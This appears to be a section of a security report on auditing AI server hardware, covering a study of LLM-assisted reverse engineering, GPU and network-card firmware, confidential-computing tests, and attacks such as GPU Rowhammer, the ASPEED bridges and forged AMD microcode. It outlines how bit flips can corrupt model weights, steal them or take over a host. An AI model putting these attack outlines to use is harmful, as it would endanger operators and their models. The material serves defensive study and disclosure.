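In all these benchmarks the agent works alone, but an operator is more likely to give the model to an analyst. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) tested this arrangement with 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty, a server with its own network protocol and an encrypted file manager, and had a language model for one of the two programs, chosen at random. Participants worked in IDA Pro and could not run the programs. They wrote down how each program worked and how someone could obtain a secret it protected.

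The researchers scored each account from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken. With a model, the novices' average rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98% before rounding, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from the experts' rate. The experts also gained slightly, but this could have been due to chance. The headline figure of 98% measures how much faster novices came to understand a program, so it does not mean that they understood twice as much.

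With a model, the experts were faster on functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, and slower on two functions that the researchers had designed themselves. The models' suggested names show the same pattern. On functions for known algorithms, 85% of the models' names were right, compared with 66% of the humans'. On the rest, 57% of the models' names and 65% of the humans' were right, a difference that could be due to chance. These results further support Schneier and Lie, at least for older models.

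Models also added clutter, as experts with a model ended up with an average of 84 recovered names, types and comments, compared with 54 without one. People who worked out more of these themselves tended to understand the program better, but the number the model inserted had no such link to understanding. The researchers suspect that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does. Analysts who asked the model for a summary and then named the function themselves tended to get better results. Nine of the ten best performers with a model also asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it.

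Asking the model to find vulnerabilities was the least useful feature, and people who used it more tended to understand less. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow because a model had suggested it, and each spent more than three times the average time on the function involved. Overall, though, the models did not make people wrong more often. Ten accounts written with a model contained a false statement about the program, as did ten written without one.

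The participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each of the two programs had fewer than 500 lines. The Windows results suggest that newer models are much better at finding real flaws. But those agents had to prove each flaw with a crash, whereas the participants could not run the programs and so had no quick way to disprove a false finding.

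## Firmware and drivers of GPUs and network cards

In the controlled tests, every agent started with a complete program it could open. Such a program isn't available for every processor inside an H100. NVIDIA ships the code for some of them as a file, but the code for others never leaves the chip.

| Part | What the customer receives | Can an outsider read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Source code | Yes |
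| User-space driver, including CUDA | Compiled libraries | Yes, as machine code for the host's CPU |
| Main GSP firmware | A signed file with each driver release | Yes, as RISC-V machine code |
| First-stage GSP code | A signed file with the driver | Encryption unconfirmed |
| FSP boot code | No file; it is in read-only memory | Only by extracting it from the chip |
| Other FSP firmware | Signed; delivery unconfirmed | Encryption unconfirmed |
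| SEC2 firmware | Delivery unconfirmed | Encryption unconfirmed |

The main GSP firmware is the most promising target for AI-assisted analysis. It is large, it manages the whole GPU, and Ghidra supports its processor. When outsiders opened it in 2021, it was stripped but not encrypted. However, its signature prevents an analyst from running a modified copy on a real GPU.

### Recording what the closed CUDA driver does

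The closed user-space driver does most of the translation from CUDA calls to GPU commands. For speed, it bypasses the kernel driver. It writes the commands to memory that the GPU can read, then writes to a "doorbell", a register that triggers the GPU to fetch new work. Reading the kernel driver's source therefore does not reveal the commands.

Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, found a way to record the commands that NVIDIA's closed driver sends to the GPU. The closed driver must ask the open kernel driver for access to the doorbell, a register used to notify the GPU of new commands. The researchers changed the open driver to also set a watchpoint, a CPU feature that pauses a program when it accesses a chosen address. Whenever the closed driver writes to the doorbell, the CPU pauses the program, and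 the open driver copies the full list of commands before the GPU receives them.

The first version detected writes to the doorbell register but could not recover the values written, because the register always reads back as zero. The researchers therefore gave the closed driver a page of ordinary memory to write to, and forwarded each value to the real register. NVIDIA's published header files explain the command format, so readers can recognise the operations in the recording.

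Yan and colleagues wanted to explain performance, such as why the driver copies small and large blocks of data differently. An auditor could use the same recordings to check where a program sends its data. But the recordings only show what the driver did during the test, so they would not include code that waits for a rare trigger. Finding that code would still require decompiling the library.

### From power-on to a running GSP

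Nova is a newer open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs in the Linux kernel. Its developers have to start the GPU's processors correctly, so they documented the process in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B200, it works like this:

1. The FSP starts from its read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. It does not wait for the host's CPU.
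2. The driver checks a register until it shows that the FSP has completed its own secure boot.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the first-stage GSP code in host memory. The message also contains a hash of that code, a public key, a signature and the settings for starting the GSP.
4. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first-stage code.
5. The first-stage code checks the main GSP firmware, loads it and starts it.

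*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, MLSys 2026) describes an earlier check, in which the FSP's read-only code authenticates further FSP firmware before running it. On boards with a separate Microchip security chip, that chip also checks this firmware.

The driver supplies both the signature and the public key in step 3. If the FSP accepted any key, an attacker could sign altered firmware and send a matching key, much as Supermicro's BMCs let the uploader choose what the signature covered. The FSP presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the chip, but customers don't receive the code that does this, so they can't confirm that the comparison works by reading the driver.

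On the older Ampere generation, SEC2 did the early checks, and the driver had to extract several pieces of code from the card's boot firmware. According to Nova's documentation, SEC2 has no part in the newer sequence. Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's own driver and found that, starting with Blackwell, the GSP can also start through SEC2. Both may be right, since Nova's page describes only the route Nova takes.

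The FSP also gives software access to settings that can change without a firmware update, including memory error correction and confidential computing mode. Two GPUs with identical firmware can therefore behave differently. An audit of the firmware file should include a record of these settings.

### Testing confidential computing from outside the GPU

In confidential computing mode, the customer's program runs in a virtual machine with encrypted memory and sends work to the GPU over an encrypted connection. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tested this on an H100, first in their 2025 study and then in the MLSys paper.

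The data crosses memory that the operator can read, so the sender must encrypt it first. A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues examined whether this always happens. Most of its experiments start with the kernel driver, which the study describes as the system's only open-source component. The researchers added code to the driver to record its messages to the GPU, then compared the records with what appeared in the shared memory. They used the names of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit to make the messages readable.

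They also tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. Their program read the whole 16 MB register area in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on:

| Result of a read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides nearly everything, but 1,042 locations still returned a value, and NVIDIA does not document what most registers do. A zero can mean either that the firewall blocked the read or that the register doesn't exist. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain the exposed registers.

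They then examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Data | What someone who controls the host could do |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | See when commands run, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory copies through the GSP | Estimate the size of large copies from how long they take |
| Reports of invalid memory accesses | See when a new report arrives |
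| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Alter a queue that feeds SEC2, though signed commands may prevent any harm |
| Commands that erase freed GPU memory | Watch the erasing and tamper with the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA's own transfers | Unknown |

Most of the weaknesses involve metadata. For example, the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves their positions in the queue readable and writable. The researchers recommended encrypting this metadata too and reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the experiments recovered a model's weights.

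However, the weights travel through CUDA, the one route they could not assess. They loaded modified libraries to watch what CUDA called, and saw it fetch one set of keys for SEC2 and another for the engines that copy data. The encryption itself happens inside closed code. They infer that large transfers such as weights must be encrypted before crossing the shared memory, because confidential mode's guarantee would otherwise fail. This is a sensible inference about the design, but the code could still contain a mistake. Yan and colleagues' recording method might help if it can be adapted to confidential mode, which protects the command queues that the method reads.

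The researchers also had to infer which processor does what. The NVIDIA patents and presentation that conflict on attestation also conflict on whether SEC2 or the FSP switches the GPU into confidential mode. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because users must trust both processors anyway. It matters more to anyone auditing the code, who needs to know which firmware to obtain.

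The researchers tested on one GPU because their server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs. They used driver versions 550 and 570, so NVIDIA may have changed some of this since.

Both studies observe the firmware from outside, by recording its inputs and outputs. A natural next step would be to decompile the main GSP firmware and see how it handles these messages. The 1,588 command names could help a model label the functions, although someone would have to match each name to the right code.

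### Flaws in the GPU driver

People found flaws in GPU drivers long before NVIDIA released any source code. GraphicsFuzz, a testing tool, rewrote small graphics programs in ways that should not change the picture, then looked for crashes and wrong images. It found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver its developers tried, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). One bug froze computers that used NVIDIA's Linux driver, and NVIDIA fixed it in 2017. The tool could catch errors that did not cause a crash because it could compare each picture with the one from the original program, but auditors of GPU firmware rarely have such a reference.

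Researchers can now look for flaws more directly, by reading the published source of the open kernel driver. In October 2025 Quarkslab described two flaws its researchers had found this way, CVE-2025-23280 and CVE-2025-23300. An ordinary program on the machine could trigger them, and the researchers used them to read and write the operating system's memory. Most of the weaknesses in the confidential computing studies were also found from source, and that work depended on changing and rebuilding the open driver.

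It is usually harder to tell how someone found a flaw in the closed parts. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw in the HGX Management Controller, another small computer on the boards of NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Someone with administrator access to the server's BMC could also gain administrator access to this controller, then run code or tamper with data. The description names the component and the consequences but not the faulty function or how the flaw was found.

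On such a system, an attacker who got past the BMC login with a bypass like the one in AMI's firmware could use the flaw to get further into the GPU hardware. NVIDIA's engineers can check the source for similar mistakes, but a customer would have to compare the firmware before and after the fix. AI tools can speed up that comparison if both versions are readable.

### AMD's accelerators

AMD publishes more of its software than NVIDIA does. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, including the compiler that produces the GPU's machine code. An auditor can therefore read AMD's equivalent of the layer that NVIDIA keeps closed, which the confidential computing researchers could not assess. AMD also publishes manuals for its accelerators' instruction sets.

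AMD's firmware differs less from NVIDIA's than its host software does. AMD's driver loads compiled files from the same Linux firmware collection as NVIDIA's, and a security processor on the chip checks them. A customer who chooses AMD for its openness can read much more of the code that runs on the host, but still needs binary analysis to examine most of the code that runs the device.

### The H20 dispute

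On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator pointed to American proposals for location tracking in exported chips and to claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Its announcement contained no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied the accusation, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the following week that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

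An outsider could test part of this. The H20 is a Hopper GPU, so its owner can read the open driver and decompile the main GSP firmware. The owner can also put a server on an isolated network and record any attempt to connect to the outside. If the GPU keeps working there for months, it probably doesn't need regular permission from NVIDIA to run.

None of these tests would find a function triggered by a particular date or by a command hidden in ordinary data. They also would not cover the FSP's boot code, the undocumented registers or the circuits themselves. An attestation report can show which firmware the GPU reports running, but not what that firmware would do in every situation.

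China's regulator could settle the matter with one repeatable demonstration of a backdoor, but NVIDIA can't prove there is no backdoor by having outsiders search the GSP firmware and find nothing. The best models in BinaryAudit missed about half of the backdoors in much smaller programs, so a clean result from a similar model on 34 MB of unfamiliar firmware would be weak evidence.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a backdoor, as with the dnsmasq function that Claude mistook for a normal feature. GPU firmware contains legitimate functions that reset the device, slow it down and refuse unapproved code. The machine code may look the same whether a vendor added such a function for maintenance or for remote control, so the auditor has to find out who can trigger it.

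### Network cards and host memory

A network card needs direct access to memory. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one computer can read or write at a specific address in another's memory without involving the second computer's CPU, as *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) explains. Some network devices can also place data directly in the CPU's caches. The BlueField-3 does all this with its own Arm processors and 32 GiB of memory, so it is more like a second server than an ordinary card.

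The main safeguard is the IOMMU, a part of the host that can restrict which memory a device reaches. It only helps if the operator turns on those restrictions. An incident at Meta shows what can happen when they are off.

Meta designed its own network card, fbnic, after years of trouble with vendors' cards. In *From ASIC to Fleet*, Gupta, Duyck and colleagues (2026) describe silent data corruption in a storage service that occurred only on servers with the new card. The card's firmware would set up an address translation, write data to host memory and then switch the translation off. If the host was slow to accept data, some writes were still waiting inside the chip when the translation was switched off, and they went out with the wrong address. Many servers ran the IOMMU in a mode that lets everything through, so the data overwrote whatever was at that address.

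Someone who read only the firmware could easily have missed this, because the three steps are in the right order. Spotting the fault also requires knowing that the chip can delay a write after the firmware has moved on as if it were finished. An AI model with a perfect decompilation would have the same problem unless it had the chip's documentation.

Meta's engineers had the source and the design. They reproduced the fault by slowing the host and turning on the IOMMU's restrictions, so that stray writes caused visible errors. As a temporary fix, they kept the servers from using the affected page of memory. The corrected firmware passed its tests five weeks after the incident began and reached the whole fleet about six weeks later.

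Problems with vendors' cards took much longer to resolve. In one case, a firmware bug made a card send endless requests to pause traffic, which cut off every server that shared the card. Meta saw this on more than 1,500 racks, and the vendor took 52 weeks to deliver a fix. Meta counted about 14 serious vendor firmware incidents over six years, and the median time to resolve them was 20 weeks.

Part of Meta's solution was to move work from the firmware to the driver. A typical vendor's driver configures the hardware through the firmware, using more than 170 kinds of command. Meta's fbnic driver configures most of the hardware directly and uses fewer than ten kinds. The driver is in the public Linux source, so anyone can read the code that sets up queues and filters. When a card malfunctions, Meta's engineers can trace the exact settings instead of waiting for a vendor to inspect its firmware.

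The card was unreliable at first, even though its maker owned the code. Unplanned unavailability among servers with fbnic began at 9.11% and took six months to fall to 0.74%, about the same as with the vendor's card. One early bug stopped about 3% of the cards from starting their servers over the network, and engineers took three weeks to find the cause. Few companies would have the resources to do this. The comparison comes from the company that built the card, and it covers general-purpose servers, not the separate networks that connect GPUs during training.

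Operators also use DPUs as a safeguard against the host. *SADRA* (2026) describes how AWS's Nitro cards and NVIDIA's BlueField can run security functions that host software cannot change. This protects a cloud provider from a customer who takes over the host. However, security tools on the host cannot inspect those functions, so a flaw in the DPU's own code becomes more serious.

### Published flaws in ConnectX and BlueField

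NVIDIA has disclosed several such flaws since October 2025:

| Flaw | Faulty part | Who could use it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23299 | Management interface | Someone with high privileges | Running code |
| CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | Command interface | A local user with a virtual function | Running code on the card |
| CVE-2026-65094 | Virtio-Net on the BlueField-3 | A malicious user of the component | Writing to chosen memory and running code |

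A virtual function is a share of a physical card that the host can assign to one virtual machine. In a cloud, its user may be a customer whom the provider has no reason to trust. The two flaws in the command interface could let that customer take over a card that also serves other customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) rates the severity of one flaw at 9.0 out of 10, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) gives the other the same score.

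The two entries have identical descriptions, so an outsider can't tell whether the same mistake occurs in two places or the flaws have different causes. The descriptions also don't indicate whether the finder worked from source, a binary or tests on a card. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* names a more specific type of error for the Virtio-Net flaw, which also scores 9.0, but a reader still can't identify the faulty function.

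According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), the October flaw affects BlueField firmware on the main release branch before version 46.1006. The July flaw covered by Lutra Security affects the same branch before 46.3008. An owner who last updated in October would therefore still be exposed to the July flaw, which is the more serious one.

AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) covers a later set of fixes, from 28 July. It uses a different numbering scheme, with thresholds such as 1.7.21 and 25.10.2, so the owner can't tell whether a card is safe without working out which component each number refers to.

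As with BMCs, the fix may also pass through the server maker. NVIDIA's October flaw became public on 22 October 2025. Dell first issued its advisory, *DSA-2026-121* (2026), more than four months later, on 3 March 2026. The advisory supplies new ConnectX firmware for PowerEdge servers but no BlueField updates.

### Links between the card and the BMC

A BMC that shares the host's network port reaches the network card through a sideband link, a separate connection on the motherboard. The card identifies the BMC's traffic by its network address and forwards it. This saves a cable, but the BMC is reachable only while the card works properly. Gupta and colleagues report that one card failure at Meta made a BMC inaccessible, so technicians had to pull the hardware out of the rack to recover it. The endless pause requests also cut off the BMC, which operators rely on when a server stops responding.

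Software can change which port the BMC uses. The command to do this requires administrator rights on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers but only an operator account on Huawei servers, according to Moore. An owner who has checked the cables therefore also needs to check the port setting.

A management bus inside the chassis connects the BMC to the network card, GPUs, power supplies and other parts. The BMC uses it to query each component's identity and status. Moore points out that the components do not have to authenticate themselves. Their responses also include a length field, and some BMC code uses that value without checking it and writes past the end of its buffers.

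An attacker would first need to control a device on the bus, such as a counterfeit part, a second-hand part with altered firmware, or a vulnerable network card. In principle, a cloud customer could take over a card through its virtual function and use it to attack the BMC. The published findings describe the two kinds of weakness separately, and this attack would need both in the same server.

Network rules do little to prevent this, because the traffic never leaves the chassis. BMC makers can add length checks to their code. That code is often readable, so AI tools should be able to help find such errors, even if nobody can inspect the firmware of the card on the other end.

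### BlueField-3 findings

The BlueField-3 has its own BMC, separate from the server's. NVIDIA documents both Redfish and IPMI on it, and lists known faults such as error files that fill its storage and make some IPMI commands fail. NVD's *CVE-2023-31037* describes an earlier flaw in the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 BMC that let a user with full privileges inject code through its IPMI software. A server with DPUs therefore has several management controllers to update, and a scan of only the server's main BMC will miss those on the DPUs.

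Moore's 2026 study followed an attack in stages, from getting in without a password to running code on the host, on platforms including the BlueField-3. It also lists NVIDIA among the companies that build on OpenBMC, where the study found login flaws. Makers change OpenBMC for their own products, so a flaw in the shared code may not be exploitable on a particular card.

runZero's list of affected implementations includes OpenBMC but does not name NVIDIA or the BlueField-3. Until NVIDIA or runZero says which flaws apply, owners would be wise to treat the card's BMC like any other and keep it on a restricted network.

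These findings concern the management controller, which is the easiest part of the card to study because it runs Linux on a well-known type of processor and much of its code is public. They reveal little about the firmware that handles network traffic.

### Why network-card firmware gets so little study

There is little public work on network card firmware, although it can access both host memory and GPU memory. In the release notes for a ConnectX-6 card, NVIDIA (2026) compares the firmware's role to that of an operating system. Customers receive the firmware as a versioned package, but several obstacles make it hard to understand.

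The biggest obstacle to analyzing this firmware is the iRISC processors in ConnectX cards, for which Ghidra has only Rudloff's partial description. Encrypted firmware images make analysis harder still on newer cards.

Testing is also difficult. A researcher can boot some BMC firmware in an emulator, but an emulator for a network card would have to imitate undocumented hardware that processes traffic at high speed. The alternative is to test on real cards, but a faulty test can disable a card or corrupt the host's memory. Meta's engineers tested every firmware release on real hardware even though they had the complete source.

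The people who know this code best work for the companies that make it or, like Meta's engineers, for very large customers. They have little reason to publish a full analysis, and a one-sentence vulnerability entry gives outsiders almost no information to start their own.

An outside team would probably do best to start with an older card such as the ConnectX-6, which predates the encrypted images. NVIDIA was still releasing firmware for it in June 2026. The team could compare versions from before and after a security fix to find the code that changed, then use that code to improve the description of the processor. It would still need several real cards to check its reading of the code.

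## Flaws in the silicon itself

Even a perfect reading of a server's code would miss flaws in its chips. A memory chip can change stored data without any program writing to it. A controller can power up with its memory open to the host, even though no firmware opened it. A CPU can verify its own updates with a weak check, in logic that customers never receive as a file.

### Rowhammer

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. To read anything in a row, the chip first activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers have exploited it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

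The attacking program only has to read its own memory repeatedly. This works without a bug in the driver or firmware, so an auditor could audit both without finding a fault.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first such attack on a separate graphics card. They tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, with a common type of graphics memory called GDDR6. That memory has a countermeasure, which notices busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It seems to track at most 16 rows in each bank, a section of the chip, so the researchers had to spread their accesses over more rows than that. This left each row with barely enough activations:

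```
activations in one refresh period    ≈ 393,000
shared among 24 rows                 ≈  16,400 each
fewest that flipped a bit            ≈  12,300
```

The small margin probably explains why they found so few flips. Four banks, with about 30 hours of testing on each, produced eight.

A single bit flip can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with five exponent bits. If the highest exponent bit changes from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 2^16, or 65,536, times as large, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A flip of this kind cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image recognition model, from 80% to below 0.1%. But two of the four flips the researchers tried landed in less important bits and had almost no effect, and they found no flip that hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

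This attack requires the attacker and victim to share a GPU and have data in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's method of partitioning a GPU between customers prevents that, as does giving each customer a whole GPU.

### From a flipped bit to the whole server

In April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), three attacks went further by targeting the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. These tables record where each program's data is and so determine what memory the program can reach. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a flipped bit in one of them to read and write all of an A6000's memory. The attack copied a language model's weights and stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. It also cut model accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in the library that does the model's arithmetic, a change that a check of the weights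 would not have detected.

The researchers then took over the host, even with the IOMMU's restrictions enabled. The GPU needs access to some of the driver's memory to work, and the driver used the data there without checking it. The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the host only with the IOMMU off.

A code audit could have prevented this last step. Gururaj Saileshwar, who worked on both studies, wrote on LinkedIn that it relied on memory errors in NVIDIA's driver. People or AI tools can look for such errors in the kernel driver's published source. Fixing them would block this route to the host, but an attacker could still read the weights on the GPU.

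### When error correction fails

NVIDIA's main advice against these attacks was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). The GPU then stores extra bits with its data, apparently eight for every 16 bytes, which let it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, and ECC may then change the data to a wrong value. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out cards with ECC off by default.

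ECC stopped the attacks of 2025 and April 2026 because bit flips were too rare for two to occur in the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made them far more common. Earlier attacks spent as much time on the rows that divert the countermeasure as on the rows that cause flips. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that cause flips and activates each up to 6.6 times as often. On an A6000 without ECC, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer on the same model of card.

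| | GPUHammer | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Cards with flips, all GDDR6 | RTX A6000 | RTX A6000 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 |
| Cards tested without flips | A100, laptop RTX 3080 | None | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and others |
| Effect | Ruins a model's accuracy | Reads and changes all GPU memory, takes over the host | Crashes the GPU, takes over the host |
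| Does ECC stop it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers could test GPUThor with ECC on only one card, the A6000, because they rented the other three and the provider offered no way to enable ECC. On average, the attack caused an error that ECC could detect but not correct about once an hour. Each error ended every program on the GPU and forced a reset. One bank reached its ninth such error in less than 18 hours, at which point the card met NVIDIA's criteria for a warranty replacement.

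One triple bit flip, which ECC did not detect, was enough to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Double flips could also be used because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects one, but this worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable memory cells took about four days, and gaining control of the GPU's memory then took less than two minutes.

### What this means for AI servers

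The H100 and B200 use a different kind of memory, HBM, which stacks the chips in layers. None of the three studies tested either GPU. GPUHammer failed on the A100 and GPUThor failed on the A30, both of which have HBM. According to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA says that the GPUThor method caused no flips on cards with HBM2e. TNW also repeats a report that the attack can still take over an A100. The paper claims only that the A100's error correction would not stop triple flips, and none of the three studies produced any flips on an A100.

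Owners of HBM cards have only limited reason for confidence. Researchers using special test equipment had earlier flipped bits in HBM2 in the laboratory after about 20,000 activations. HBM3 also has error correction inside the chip, which can hide single flips from testers. And the A6000 itself seemed only slightly vulnerable in 2025.

NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, when an embargo on GPUThor ended. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, summarises the new advice as using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA has not assigned a CVE number, so scanners that look up CVEs won't flag vulnerable cards.

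Monitoring can also miss errors. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and a triple flip that ECC gets wrong doesn't trigger the repair mechanism that an administrator might be watching.

### The ASPEED bridges

ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 BMC chips contain hardware bridges that let the host read and write all of the BMC's memory. ASPEED included them so that engineers could recover a BMC during development or run its hardware without BMC firmware. Several of the bridges are enabled when the chip powers up.

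*CVE-2019-6260* (2019), an account by one of the flaw's five discoverers, explains that anyone with administrator rights on the host can copy or replace the BMC's firmware, change its passwords in memory, or stop it until somebody cuts the power. They don't need a BMC password. The flaw affected OpenBMC and the firmware of AMI and Supermicro because all of them ran on the same chips. It is especially serious where a cloud provider rents out whole servers, because the customer has administrator rights on the host and could leave altered firmware in the BMC for the next customer.

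Firmware can switch the bridges off but can't remove them, and even switching them off is awkward:

- The setting that disables one of the bridges blocks only writing, so the host can still read the BMC's memory.
- Blocking reads as well disables other functions, including the host's control of some serial ports.
- One type of BMC restart turns the bridges back on until the firmware disables them again.

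Firmware can leave a bridge open by omitting the instruction that closes it, even if every instruction it does contain is correct. An auditor will notice the omission only by knowing how the chip behaves at power-up, which is described in ASPEED's programming guide rather than in the code.

OpenBMC's developers made their fix optional because only the people responsible for each board know which of these features it uses. Other makers were slow to fix the flaw, nicknamed Pantsdown. Moore notes that ASPEED's affected chips were still shipping years after 2019. In 2022, Eclypsium's *Quanta Servers (Still) Vulnerable to Pantsdown* showed that an attacker with remote access to the operating system could run code on the BMCs of some Quanta servers.

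The internet company Cloudflare then checked its own Quanta servers. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly report that only some of the firmware versions were vulnerable. An owner therefore can't tell from the server model alone whether a machine is vulnerable, and a direct test is more reliable. IBM wrote a program that tries the bridges from outside the BMC and reports which ones respond, so it checks the actual state of the hardware, whatever the firmware was supposed to do.

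### AMD's microcode signatures

A CPU's microcode breaks complex instructions into simpler steps. Makers can correct some CPU faults by issuing microcode patches, which the server's boot firmware or operating system reloads at every start. The CPU is supposed to accept only patches signed by its maker.

In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could get around this check. They had worked out how AMD's CPUs validate a patch and obtained a secret key from inside the chip. *EntrySign* (spq, 2025), a talk by one of Google's engineers, says the flaw lets the researchers run their own microcode on every generation from Zen to Zen 5 and change what the CPU's instructions do.

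The mistake was in the choice of a mathematical function. A signature normally covers a short hash of a file, and it is secure only if nobody can make a second file with the same hash. AMD used a function called CMAC instead:

`check value = CMAC(key, patch)`

CMAC is designed to show that a message came from someone who has the key. Anyone with the key can adjust a different patch until it produces the same check value, and AMD's signature is then valid for that patch too. Every CPU must contain the key to compute the check value, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others that share it. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that the key from an old Zen 1 chip was a published example key, which AMD had kept using until at least Zen 4.

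Anyone who could read the checking routine would probably have questioned its use of CMAC. In that sense this is a code flaw, but only AMD could read the code. Outsiders could at least download the file containing Supermicro's faulty signature check.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the host to load a forged patch, and the patch disappears when the CPU restarts. The risk is therefore modest for many owners, but it is much greater in confidential computing, where the operator has those rights and is a possible attacker.

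### How far AMD's update went

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash. It also updates a separate security processor, so the new check is in place before the CPU's main cores can try to load an altered patch. This flaw can be properly repaired on chips AMD has already sold, unlike Rowhammer or the flaw in the ASPEED bridges.

The repair has been slow to reach servers. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (April 2026), an operating system update can't complete it, and the owner needs new boot firmware from the server's maker. Without that firmware, the CPU can't verify patches in the new format, so the operating system falls back to the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. A server whose maker never supplies the firmware therefore keeps the old check and misses later microcode fixes for unrelated flaws.

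As a useful side effect, the flaw made it possible for researchers to examine AMD's microcode. *CustomProcessingUnit*, by Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, had pointed out before Google's discovery that microcode is confidential, which prevents independent audits. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes using unpatched AMD systems to examine the microcode built into the chip and to write tools for studying it.

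### What makers publish about hardware faults

Intel and AMD publish errata, which list the known faults in each CPU family, usually with a short description, the possible effects and any workaround. AMD's list for its old K7 processors even included a fault in the microcode update mechanism, caused by a self-test that did not properly check the memory that holds patches. But owners see only the faults the maker has found and decided to publish.

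No comparable public list appears to exist for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA publishes security notices and driver release notes, and the source code of its open kernel driver contains some workarounds for hardware faults. The code is useful to an auditor, although a workaround doesn't necessarily explain the fault behind it.

Other information reaches only some customers, or none:

| Information | Who receives it |
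|---|---|
| AMD's microcode fix | AMD's own customers from 17 December 2024, under embargo; the public learned of the flaw on 3 February 2025 |
| Quanta's fix for the ASPEED bridges | Quanta's customers, privately |
| Part of NVIDIA's procedure for checking ECC | Possibly only users with a login to its partner portal |
| The contents of CPU microcode | The maker |
| The purpose of most H100 control registers | NVIDIA |

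The second entry comes from Binary Defense and the third from TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

The people who find a flaw may not be shown the fix. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, first saw AMD's patch in January 2025, when the computer maker ASUS released it early by mistake. An embargo gives makers time to prepare updates, but owners who haven't been told about the flaw can't protect themselves in the meantime. The GPUThor embargo lasted almost four months.

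Whether other companies learn of a CPU flaw sometimes depends on who finds it. In 2015 a Google engineer helped discover an Intel CPU bug that let one virtual machine freeze the whole host. In *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015*, danluu argues that other cloud companies were lucky that Google chose to share the discovery.

### What AI can contribute

People did the technical work behind GPUThor and GPUBreach, and both papers disclose using language models only to edit the text. This is weak evidence of what current models could do, and parts of the work look well suited to an agent. A Rowhammer test has a clear result, much like a crash, because the program writes a known pattern, runs the test and checks whether any bits have changed. An agent could write many variants, run them overnight and keep those that cause more flips.

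Searching hardware for flaws is slower and more expensive than searching software for bugs. The Windows agents could restart a virtual machine after each crash, but a Rowhammer test needs a real card and can take days. It can also permanently use up the card's spare memory rows, so such an agent should not run on production GPUs. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a card that shows no bit flips may be sound or may need a different test.

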